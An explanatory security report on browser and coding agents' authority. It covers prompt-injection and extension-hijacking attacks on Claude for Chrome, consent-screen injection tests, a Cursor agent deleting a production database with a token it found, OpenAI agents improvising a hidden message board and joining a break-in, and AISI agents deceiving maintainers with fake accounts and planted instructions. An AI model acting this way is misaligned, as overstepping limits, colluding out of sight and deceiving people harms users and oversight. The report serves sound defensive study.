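In April, the security company LayerX found that Claude for Chrome accepted commands from any script running on Claude's website, including scripts that another extension had put there. An extension with no permissions could send Claude any prompt and have it act in Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. LayerX named the flaw ClaudeBleed and called it a confused-deputy problem.

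In May, Anthropic responded by adding approval steps and limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks. According to CyberScoop, LayerX called the May 6 fix partial and could still take over the agent in some cases.

Another company, Manifold Security, then found that other extensions could still start the nine tasks, because Claude for Chrome did not check whether a click came from a person or a script. Some of the tasks read the user's email, latest Google document and calendar. The user still has to approve the task in the default mode, but not in a mode called "Act without asking". Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that the May fix limited what other programs could request but not which programs could send requests.

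The Hacker News (2026) examined the version that was current in July and confirmed Manifold's findings. The table gives the position on July 14.

| Weakness | What another extension could reach | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude accepted any command from a script on its website | Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub, with any prompt | Anthropic had limited callers to nine tasks |
| Claude accepted clicks made by a script | The nine tasks, including reading email, a document and the calendar | Not fixed |
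| The address of Claude's side panel could turn off approval | Nothing directly, but another flaw could make this usable | Not fixed |

Anthropic closed Manifold's report on clicks because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said was not yet completely fixed. It did not treat the side-panel setting as a vulnerability because only the extension sets it, for tasks the user has chosen to run unattended.

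The text of each task came from Anthropic's own extension, so a model that resisted prompt injection better would not have solved the click problem. Manifold got the same results with three Anthropic models. In August, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* attributed the wider release to improved defences, including safeguards against prompt injection.

More than one company's products had this problem. In September, *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that a single extension could take over AI features in five products, including Chrome, Edge and Comet. In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described how an extension that controlled Claude's website could also run code through Anthropic's desktop agent, using a feature the company is retiring.

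*Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) distinguishes bugs like these from the authority an agent has while it works. Vendors can fix the bugs, but a patch doesn't change that authority. Reducing it requires limiting which sites the agent can use.

### Sets of readable and writable sites in Chrome

Google designed such a limit for Chrome, and *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, December 2025) describes it. The agent launched as "auto browse" in January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026).

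In the full design, each task has a set of read-only origins, where the agent may read pages, and a set of read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. The browser does not give the model content from any other origin, even if that content is embedded in a page the agent is reading. This would prevent the accidental leak from embedded pages in the BrowserOS test, as long as the embedded site was not part of the task.

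The model that plans the task can propose a new site, but a separate gating function decides whether the site is relevant. That function does not receive web content, so a page cannot give it instructions directly. Chrome also limits the model to known public addresses when it writes a web address itself, because an address can contain private data.

To see how much the sets could help, suppose a user is signed in to 12 sites. The agent could read any of the 12 and then act on any of the other 11, which gives 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs. Reading a bank page and then posting on Reddit is one pair, and reading Reddit and then acting at the bank is another. With *r* read-only sites and *w* read-writable sites, the number is

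pairs = *w* × (*r* + *w* − 1)

because information can reach each writable site from every other site in the two sets.

| Limit for a task | Calculation | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None, with 12 signed-in sites | 12 × 11 | 132 |
| One writable site, with the other 11 readable | 1 × 11 | 11 |
| Three sites, all writable | 3 × 2 | 6 |
| Two read-only sites and one writable site | 1 × 2 | 2 |

The Comet task needed one readable site and no writable ones, which leaves no pairs of a readable site and a writable one. With those sets, the agent could not have opened Gmail or replied on Reddit, even if it had followed the hidden instructions.

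Chrome's protection may be weaker than in the two-pair example. Parker writes that the first version tracked only the read-writable set. If every site a task needs goes into that set, three sites leave six pairs, as in the third row. If the browser does not restrict reading, one writable site leaves 11 pairs.

*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), Google's August account of the design, describes limiting the agent to sites relevant to the task, but does not distinguish sites it can read from sites it can write to. Neither Google account gives an attack rate with the limit in place.

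The count treats every pair as equally serious, although some matter more than others. It also includes only the 12 signed-in sites. A public page with a comment box can receive data from any of them, so letting the agent write there adds 12 pairs to the unrestricted total.

### Who chooses the sites, and what the count misses

According to Google, Gemini chooses which sites to use and shows the user a plan before it starts. The user can reject a bad plan, but may not know which sites a task needs. The gating function can also mistakenly allow too few sites, so that the agent cannot finish the task, or too many, which makes more pairs possible. Parker expected to adjust this balance after seeing how people used the feature. Google's *Gemini in Chrome*, a help page for administrators, lists policies that allow or block particular addresses, so an organization can make some of these decisions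 in advance.

The sets help least with tasks that need many sites. One of Berschadski's examples is an agent that signs in to several billing systems to collect and reconcile invoices. Suppose there are ten billing sites and one accounting site. The agent has to click to download each invoice, so every site must be writable. That leaves 11 × 10 = 110 pairs, not far below the 132 without a limit.

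Splitting the work into ten tasks would help. Each task would use one billing site and the accounting site, which makes two pairs per task and 20 in total. The agent would have to start each task with an empty history, because otherwise it could carry data from one billing site to the next.

Webmail is a harder problem because many sites let users reset a forgotten password by email, so an agent that can read an inbox may be able to get into sites outside its sets. A task limited to webmail has no pairs by the formula, yet the agent could find a reset code in one message and send it to a stranger in another. In the Comet case, a code in Gmail was enough to get into a Perplexity account.

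The count also excludes transfers within one site. For example, GitHub hosts private code and public discussions on the same origin, so neither the same-origin policy nor Chrome's sets would prevent an agent from copying a secret from private code into a public discussion.

### A separate browser profile

A simpler way to limit an agent is to give it its own browser profile. Each profile has its own cookies, so the agent is signed in only where the user has signed in from that profile. If the user has signed in to three sites there, the agent has six pairs. This limit does not depend on a model deciding which sites are relevant. Each profile also has its own extensions, so if the agent's profile had only Claude for Chrome installed, a rogue extension in the user's main profile would not be able to reach the agent directly.

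The disadvantage is that sign-ins remain in the agent's profile after a task ends. Someone who signs in to a new site for each errand may eventually have as many accounts in that profile as in their own. The profile protects an account only if the user never adds it or signs out afterwards, whereas site sets can change for each task.

Google's Gemini Spark, an assistant for longer tasks, can use either the user's own browser, with all its sign-ins, or a separate remote browser. In the remote browser, the task stops when a site requires a sign-in, and the user has to take over. Chaikin and Sahib recommend keeping agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing, since a task like summarizing a Reddit discussion does not require access to email.

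Neither Hossen nor Wang and colleagues tested a separate profile, so their attack rates do not show how much one would help. A separate profile would help little with the invoice task, because the agent must be signed in to the accounts an attacker might want.

### Confirmation before sensitive actions

Requiring confirmation leaves the agent signed in, but a person must approve certain steps. Google's examples include sending messages, changing data, submitting forms and opening sites with sensitive financial or health information. Chrome also hands some steps to the user, such as completing a payment. Google's examples do not include reading an inbox, although a message there may contain a password reset code.

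Wang and colleagues added a more specific confirmation to BrowserOS. Their system, SOPGuard, tracks which sites the agent's data came from and asks the user before the agent writes data from one site into another. In tests with GPT-5.4 and hand-written attacks, the leak rate ranged from 3% to 100% without SOPGuard, depending on the two sites, and was zero with it. The agent took about 2% to 6% longer, and the researchers found that it was not significantly less successful at ordinary tasks.

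A transfer that the user approves does not count as a violation in this study, so zero violations means that SOPGuard stopped the agent and asked for approval. People might still approve a harmful transfer, just as most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command. A prompt that names the two sites may be easier to judge than a shell command, but the benchmark did not measure what people would choose.

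A browser could reduce prompts by asking the user only when a page looks malicious. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors for this purpose, and none was reliable enough. One missed at most 1% of the pages with planted instructions but wrongly flagged 6% to 44% of the clean ones, depending on the site.

Where the confirmation appears also matters. Many services already show a consent screen before giving another program access to an account. Hossen used a made-up service to test whether agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 would approve such a request themselves. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page about a billing export. A two-sentence note on the page presented an access review as part of the work. The agent followed a link and approved a third party's access to the user's workspace.

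In another scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup. The page supplied an outside address to receive the account's billing events, and the agent registered it. Both changes would last after the agent's session ended.

Hossen compared results under three conditions: no defence, an instruction to the model, and a check at the service. Under the instruction, only the user's task could authorize an approval. The check compared each request with the exact account and program, or the exact address, that the user had named before the agent started.

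| Defence | Unauthorized actions completed | Requested actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 of 73 | 19 of 19 |
| Instruction to the model | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Check at the service | 0 of 70 | 73 of 73 |

Hossen tested the instruction only with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on the consent screen. The result also depended on the pages' wording and layout. With the same instruction, only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded on a version that labelled the parties and used more familiar terms for access requests. A test on clearly labelled pages could therefore make an instruction seem much safer than it is.

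The agents still sent the forbidden request in all 70 runs with the check, and the service refused it. The result therefore depends less on the model than it would with an instruction. The models differed when the user named one account and the page requested access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs, while GPT-5.5 did not try in any of its eight.

A consent screen inside a web page is a poor safeguard against an agent that can click on it. The browser can show its own prompt outside the page, where the agent has no control, but an injection may still influence the person who answers. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the service blocked, the agent's final report advised the user to approve the access review. A user who trusted the report could have granted the access that the service had just blocked.

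Outside an experiment, such a check would require the service's cooperation, because the service would need to know that an agent was using the session and receive the user's limits through a channel that web pages could not alter. Users would also have to give more specific instructions. If someone asks an agent to "complete any pending setup tasks" without naming an address, the check rejects every address on the page, including a legitimate one. The check also protects only the forms where the service has installed it, and the agent's cookies still work everywhere else the user is signed in.

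## API tokens that reach further than the task

A browser cookie lets an agent act as a signed-in person. Programs usually send API tokens instead, and the service checks what a token allows, not who is holding it. Developers often keep tokens in files on their computers, where an agent with permission to read files and run shell commands can find them.

### A token made for custom domains

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, customers and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live production database that PocketOS's customers depended on, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page.

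In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes how the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It looked for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a single request, and the production volume was gone nine seconds later.

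Crane had made the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses people use to reach a service. The token also allowed every other operation in Railway's API, including deleting volumes. Crane did not know this, and says Railway gave no warning when it issued the token.

Railway's account agrees on the sequence. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that nobody had told it to delete a database, and that the API carried out the request because the token was valid. The two sides disagree about the token. Crane says that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, so that every one was "effectively root", meaning it had an administrator's rights. Abdelwahab says that this token was of the broadest kind and that narrower ones existed. Railway's *Public API* lists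 three kinds that users can create:

| Token | What it reaches |
|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can access, in all workspaces |
| Workspace | One workspace |
| Project | One environment in one project |

Each side is partly right. A project token for staging could not have touched production, so Crane was wrong about environments. But none of the three kinds of token is limited to particular operations, so Crane could not have made one for domains alone. If the domains belonged to the production environment, as customers' addresses usually do, even a project token would have covered the environment containing the database, and Abdelwahab's claim that "the right scope existed" would be overstated.

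Several limits that people were relying on did not apply to this request.

| Expected limit | Who relied on it | Why it did not stop the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The token was for custom domains | Crane | The purpose existed only in Crane's mind, not in the token |
| Rules in the prompt against destructive actions | Crane and Cursor | The model could disregard them |
| A choice of narrower tokens | Railway | The steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious, as Railway admits |
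| 48 hours to undo a deletion | Railway | It covered deletions from the dashboard but not this API call |

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused the action, but an account token would have made that guess wrong.

When Crane wrote, about 30 hours after the deletion, the newest backup the company could recover was three months old. Railway later restored all the data. It also extended the undo period to the API, as one of its staff explained in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* An undo period works regardless of how the deletion request came about, and it would have limited this incident to an outage of minutes or hours.

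### Tools, scopes and values

Three different limits could have applied to the agent's request, and people often take one for another.

| Limit | What it controls | At PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Tool exposure | Which tools the agent can call | The agent had a shell, which can send a request to any web address |
| Token scope | Which operations and resources the service allows with the token | Everything in the account |
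| Per-call authorization | Whether the agent may make this call with these values | Nothing compared the volume with the task |

Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, which has a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". A fixed set limits what an agent can do through that server, but it would not have affected the agent at PocketOS, which called the API from a shell. And if the set includes a tool for deleting volumes, an agent could still use it on the wrong volume.

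Besides limiting which tools the agent can see and what values each call can contain, Surapani and colleagues would control whether the current step may use a tool at all and how much of the result goes back to the model. A support agent that needs a customer's delivery address, for example, could receive the record with the payment details removed.

### Default roles in Amazon's AgentCore

Cloud platforms often give programs a role instead of a long-lived token. A role is a named set of permissions, and a program that takes it on receives temporary credentials. These credentials expire soon, but until then they can grant access as broad as a long-lived token would.

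Unit 42 (2026), the security research team of Palo Alto Networks, examined the roles that a starter toolkit creates for agents on AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running them. By default, one agent's role allowed it to:

- read the stored memories of every agent in the company's account
- download the packaged software of other agents and of unrelated programs
- start any other agent
- run code in any of the account's code interpreters

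An interpreter on AgentCore has its own role, and code that an agent sends to it runs with that role's permissions. An agent with few permissions could therefore act through an interpreter that has many. The agent's own role lists permission to call interpreters, but not what each interpreter can do.

Unit 42 reported this to Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in November 2025. AWS replied that nobody should use these automatically created roles in production, and added a warning to the documentation. The advice is sound, but it relies on developers to replace the role before they put a working prototype into service.

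*A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports that Sergio Garcia of the security company BeyondTrust found a flaw in AgentCore's function for installing Python packages. The function did not check package names well enough, so a malicious name could run commands in the interpreter's sandbox. If the customer had attached a role to the interpreter, those commands could obtain the role's temporary credentials.

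AWS fixed the function in April 2026, Garcia found a way around the fix, and AWS fixed it again in July. For developers who cannot update, AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) advises against passing untrusted or model-generated package names to the function.

The commands ran entirely inside the sandbox. The danger came from the role attached to the interpreter, because AWS accepts the role's credentials for anything the role allows, including access to data stored elsewhere in the account. An interpreter without a role would have had no such credentials to leak.

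### How MiniScope chooses scopes

Services that use OAuth publish a list of scopes, each of which allows certain operations. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, choose among them automatically. The agent first submits a plan with the API calls it intends to make. MiniScope then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call, counting a scope's cost as the number of operations it allows. With *x*(*s*) equal to 1 if scope *s* is in the set and 0 if not:

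minimize the sum of cost(*s*) × *x*(*s*) over all scopes

so that, for every planned call, at least one chosen scope allows it

Suppose an agent has to read a calendar event and look up the calendar's time zone, and the service offers four scopes.

| Scope | Operations allowed | Reads the event | Looks up the time zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 4 | Yes | No |
| Settings | 5 | No | Yes |
| Basics | 6 | Yes | Yes |
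| Full access | 37 | Yes | Yes |

Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately gives Events and Settings, with a combined score of 9. Basics covers both calls with a lower score of 6, so MiniScope selects it. Real scope lists have similar overlaps. In Google Calendar, an app can access 24 of the 37 operations through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

The user then approves the scopes once, for the session, or permanently. The agent gets a session token and never holds the real credential. MiniScope checks each call against the approved scopes before adding the credential and passing the call on.

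In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. Deleting the email would require a wider scope, so the user gets a request for full access to Gmail and has a chance to notice that something is wrong.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on made-up requests for ten real services. When language models chose scopes from the same information, three commercial models from 2025 found the least permissive sufficient set in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20% to 34%. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the simulated user's habits.

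The researchers also looked at nine connectors through which ChatGPT and Claude reached outside services in 2025. Six requested more than their tools required.

| Connector | Operations allowed by the requested scopes | Operations allowed by MiniScope's choice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
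| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail connector gave the agent tools only for reading email, but the scopes on its token also allowed changing and deleting email. An attacker who stole the token could therefore have changed or deleted messages, which the agent could not do with its own tools.

Counting operations is a crude measure of risk because it gives reading a label the same weight as deleting a mailbox. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) gives an example. To read a project's details in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, a developer can request either of two scopes. The first allows 286 operations in 10 services, including some that change data. The second allows 565 operations in 27 services but is read-only. MiniScope, which counts operations, would favour the first. A company that feared deletion more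 than disclosure would want the second, and would have to give MiniScope a different measure of risk, which its design permits.

Xu looked for such conflicts in the tables that Microsoft and Google publish. About 30% to 33% of the tasks built from Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365, had no single smallest set of permissions, compared with 3.2% of the tasks built from Google's services. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the rates may be different for the tasks agents do at work.

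Six frontier models made 1,708 choices among sets of permissions. In 99.0% of the choices, they picked a set that contained no smaller sufficient set. But in 22.1% of the choices, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures: the number of operations, writes, services and administrative functions.

### The narrowest scope on the list

A developer can request only the permissions a service offers. *OAuthHub* (2026) gives the example of Doodle, a meeting-scheduling app that needs to know when a user is free and to create events. Its Google permissions let it download any calendar the user can see and edit events on all of them. It receives event titles and descriptions, then discards everything except the free and busy times. *MiniScope*'s diagram of Google Calendar's scopes includes one for free and busy times, so Doodle may have been able to request narrower read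 access. But the diagram shows no scope that lets an app create events without also letting it edit them.

Railway users ran into the same limit. In a forum thread started by mariocodesforfun, a reply explained that a token should inherit its user's access to the workspace. A user later asked in the thread for a read-only token to use with AI agents. By contrast, when an application connects through OAuth, Railway lets the user choose which workspaces or projects to share.

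If the service offers nothing narrow enough, a program between the agent and the service can refuse some of the calls that the token allows. MiniScope's checker works this way, and someone could write a similar one that passed on only Railway's domain operations. The token itself would be as powerful as before, so the agent must have no other way to get it. At PocketOS, a checker in front of the agent's usual tools would have made no difference while a copy of the token sat in a readable file. (A macaroon's holder can narrow it, but only for a service that accepts macaroons.)

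### One payout, checked in five stages

Narrowing a token's scope does not restrict the values an agent puts into a call. Zhu and colleagues say that MiniScope does not protect against an injection that changes only those values. An agent allowed to send payouts could then send one to the wrong account.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, where "capability gates" refers to which tools are exposed to an agent, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of common frameworks for building agents. The audit covered LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. None of them checks by default whether the values in a call are allowed.

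LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check that the input has the right form, and run the tool. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer restrict the actions and the key, but within those limits it passes on the amount, customer and other details that the model supplied. Developers can add their own checks to all three. Stripe's remote servers may also have checks that the audit could not cover.

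Mellafe Zuvic proposes ScopeGate, a program that contains no language model and decides whether to allow each call before it runs. Suppose a shop lets its agent send payouts of up to $500 to one verified account. The agent reads an email with a false account number and tries to send $300 there.

| Stage | Requirement | This payout |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The shop's policy lists the payout tool | Passes |
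| Authorization | The account is on the verified list | Fails, so ScopeGate refuses the call |
| Money ceiling | The amount is an ordinary number from 0 to 500 | Would pass |
| Idempotency | The application has supplied a key that marks the request, so that a repeat does not pay twice | Would pass if the key is there |
| Default deny | All the other checks passed without an error | Fails |

The account number has the right form and the amount is modest, so the problem only shows up when the number is checked against the verified list. The list therefore has to come from the shop and never from a model's output. Otherwise the email that changed the account number might also get the new number onto the list.

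Mellafe Zuvic tested a similar case in LangChain with an imitation payment system. The model's output was fixed in advance as a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's normal path made the change, but ScopeGate blocked it.

How often a gate has to block an action depends on the model. In a companion test of 27 models, the injected text presented the forbidden action as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60% of the time on average, and the 15 flagship models 19%, though one flagship, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, never did. These rates count attempts in a test environment, not actual losses.

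ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get past it using altered spellings, wrong data types and odd amounts. Writing these attempts had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which had a rule to refuse amounts above the ceiling. The rule let through NaN, a special value meaning "not a number", because computers treat "NaN is greater than 500" as false. ScopeGate now requires the amount to lie within the range.

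In a further test, the model GLM-5.2 tried 40 times to get past ScopeGate and received the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorized calls. Of the other 11 attempts, nine were malformed and two were harmless.

In a separate test, the gate also allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten calls are too few to estimate reliably how often it wrongly refuses one. A gate that wrongly refused one legitimate call in five would still allow all ten about 11% of the time.

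The same person designed ScopeGate and its tests, all the payments were simulated, and nobody has reported how it performs in a working business. The rules also allow some bad payments. In the shop's case, an injection could still cause a $500 payout to the verified account when no money was owed. It could cause several such payouts if each had a new key, because the ceiling applies to each call separately.

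A larger gap is that ScopeGate checks only the calls that reach it. The tested version ran inside the application, around the agent's tools, so an agent with a shell and a payment token could bypass it by calling the payment service directly, as Cursor called Railway. Mellafe Zuvic also describes placing ScopeGate at a gateway for all outgoing traffic, which could catch such a call, but did not test this.

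Amazon sells a check of this kind. According to Barking Iguana, a training site for AWS exams, AgentCore's policy feature checks every tool call that goes through its gateway against written rules before the tool runs, and the agent's role separately limits which AWS operations it can use. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reported that AWS also previewed separate identities for individual agents in December 2026.

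### Neglected least privilege, and agents that search

Many engineers see nothing new in the PocketOS case. The blogger rentierdigital writes that the token "should not have existed, regardless of who used it", and points out that several other providers offer finer scopes for free. Excessive scopes are older than agents. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites a finding that 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web request scopes they do not need. Microsoft (2026) recommends familiar remedies for agents, such as giving each one a managed identity and roles with only the privileges it needs.

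This view is right about the remedies. A narrower token, a token stored elsewhere or an undo period in the API would each have prevented the loss or made it brief, and none requires understanding language models.

The agent had a task in staging and got into production with a token it found along the way. By Crane's account, nobody decided to give it that access. The Freedom of the Press Foundation leaves this out when it writes that the developer gave the model access to production.

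A forgotten token in an unrelated file used to be dangerous mainly if an intruder got into the computer or someone published the file by mistake. A colleague repairing a test environment would seldom search other files for a key, and would probably ask before using one made for something else. A coding agent routinely reads files and runs commands, so when a missing credential blocks its task, looking for another is an obvious next step.

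Smith (2026), in *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials*, describes a milder case at a customer of HYPR, which sells identity software for agents. An engineer was doing design work with an agent on a laptop already signed in to AWS. The agent needed details of the customer's AWS systems and used the engineer's sign-in to get them.

Two anecdotes, one of them from a vendor, are reason enough for a developer to read permission to open files and run shell commands as permission to use any working credential in those files, unless a sandbox keeps the agent from reading the credential or reaching the service. They do not show how often agents use credentials they find. To find out what the agent can do, someone has to search the same files first and count everything each token allows, whatever it was created for.

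## A package service and open internet access: two incidents of 2026

The agent at PocketOS had to search for its credential. But in two incidents that became public in the summer of 2026, organizations testing AI models gave agents a connection for downloading software, and the agents found other uses for it. OpenAI connected its agents to a package service inside its own network, while the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, connected its agents to the open internet.

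### One credential for installing software

OpenAI trains and tests many agents on virtual computers in the cloud, called sandboxes, and blocks internet access for some tasks. Because the agents still need software packages, OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a package manager that it hosted itself, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Artifactory downloaded packages from the internet and passed them on, so the sandboxes did not have to contact outside servers. OpenAI also meant the agents to work in isolation from one another in most settings.

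Many sandboxes used the same Artifactory credential. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI refers to "shared reader credentials", but the agents could also write files with them. The earliest known file dates from April 20.

On May 12, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began finding notes like it, and over time the notes grew into a message board. The agents built the board with the credential OpenAI had given them, "without exploiting a vulnerability".

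One agent stored a note in Artifactory, which handled it like any other file, and another agent read it while looking through the same service. The agents did not need a network connection between their sandboxes.

A list of one agent's permissions would have included the package service but no other agent. The agent had permission to write to the service because its credential allowed it, even though OpenAI had provided the credential for installing software. Its ability to influence another agent was authority rather than permission, because it also depended on that agent reading the note and acting on it. To find the channel, someone would have had to compare the agents' lists and notice the same writable service on all of them, or draw the grants as a graph.

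If *n* agents can all write to a service and read from it, the number of possible sender and receiver pairs is

pairs = *n* × (*n* − 1)

Ten agents form 90 ordered pairs. The roughly 1,200 agents that used a later version of the board form about 1.4 million, and OpenAI had not intended any of these pairs.

| What the service could do | Part of its stated purpose? | First known use | Who noticed, and when |
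|---|---|---|---|
| Supply software packages | Yes | Normal use | OpenAI provided it for this |
| Store files and share them between agents | No | First file April 20, first note May 12 | One internal team in late May; security responders on June 27 |
| Fetch other pages from the internet | No, and it took a flaw | May 26 | The same team, at about the same time |
| Give an agent an administrator's rights | No, and it took a flaw | June 26 | Security responders on July 5 |

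The lower two rows are ordinary security bugs, which JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, could fix. A bug fix would not have removed the message board, because a package service is meant to store and share files. Agents also used the board to share what they had learned about reaching the internet, which helped them exploit the bugs.

### Wiping the board

The team that saw an agent using the board in late May also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue.

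On July 4, the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator rights, and OpenAI took the service offline. Over two days, it removed the shared credential from new tasks, blocked the vulnerable routes, restricted the kinds of requests agents could make and rebuilt the service. The rebuild erased the messages as a side effect. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not yet know about the board or understand its significance.

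The tests resumed on July 7. By the next day, agents had a new message board, where they wrote messages in folder names instead of in files. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied this second board for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that an agent could post on it with only the minimal permissions for installing packages.

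Agents also left messages by requesting pages with made-up names, which Artifactory kept where other agents could see them. A read request can therefore store a message if the service keeps a shared record of requests. Even before the agents wrote to one another, they could see which packages others were fetching, because Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate.

The channel is hard to close by editing permissions. Giving each agent its own credential would show who wrote a note, but others could still read it. Removing the right to write files would have stopped the May notes, but not messages in a shared record of requests. Closing the channel completely would require showing each agent only its own activity. This would lose some of the benefit of a shared store, since the service might have to download the same package many times.

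Erasing the messages also did not change what the agents had learned. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the July activity while the first board existed. When the company later reviewed that training, it found that agents had learned to improvise channels in rare cases, and that training had reinforced the behaviour.

### What the agents did with the second board

In the first message on the main July board, an agent asked for help with a task it had decided was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents with unrelated tasks divided up work, handed over their notes when their time ran out, and set up personal mailboxes. Between July 11 and 13, about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, after agents reached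 the internet through the package service.

Messages on the board also affected what agents were willing to do. In a case OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems because the user had not asked for it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization and continued. The second agent had no right to authorize anything, so under the attenuation rules for delegation its message would have granted no rights.

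Wijk and colleagues report that many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and that a few declined to join. The researchers searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a person. They found between three and six, none of which tried. OpenAI had given the agents no obvious way to contact a person, and one agent that considered reporting exposed secrets noted that it had no user to tell.

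The outside investigation covered only June 26 to July 13, so the account of the first notes in May rests on OpenAI alone. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, but the investigators say they noted any omission important to their conclusions. They had too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They did not notice it lying, but say they might have missed it.

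### Internet access at AISI

To test whether models can carry out cyberattacks, AISI gives agents a challenge on a simulated network. For a comparison of two such networks in July 2026, it gave the agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), this let them download the tools they needed and gave them the same conditions as a capable human attacker. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

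In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organizations without AISI's approval. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. None involved breaking out of the sandbox, because the set-up included an internet connection.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
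| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

These shares are a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, which a smaller test could have missed. The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and instructions for reusing them, which later agents found and used.

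GitHub therefore served as an intermediary for these agents, as Artifactory had for OpenAI's, but AISI could not rebuild GitHub. AISI had to ask GitHub for help, and the company suspended the agent's account and worked with AISI to remove what the agent had left behind, according to the law firm Lowenstein.

| What internet access allowed | Part of its stated purpose? | What agents did | Who noticed, and when |
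|---|---|---|---|
| Download tools | Yes | Normal use | AISI provided it for this |
| Publish | No | Proposed malicious code to a public project | A GitHub user and a maintainer, while the agent was active; AISI on July 28 |
| Persuade | No | Wrote to real people under false identities | AISI, in its review from July 28 |
| Store and share | No | Left accounts and messages for later agents | Later agents, which used them; AISI in the same review |

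AISI almost certainly knew that an agent with internet access can publish things and write to people. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. AISI misjudged what the agents would do with the connection, whereas the people in charge at OpenAI had missed a function of the package service.

### The maintainer's decision

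In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent seems to have mistaken the project for part of its challenge, according to the technical report excerpted in Willison (2026). The agent could propose a change through GitHub, as anyone with an account can, but only the project's maintainers could accept it.

The maintainers were therefore intermediaries with rights that the agent lacked, like the payment reviewer in bank C. The agent created a second account and used it to pose as an independent reviewer and endorse the code. That account had no right to accept the change either, but its endorsement might have influenced someone who could.

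When a GitHub user warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used the second account to back up the denial. It also emailed maintainers under invented names and planted instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read the proposal. A maintainer refused the code.

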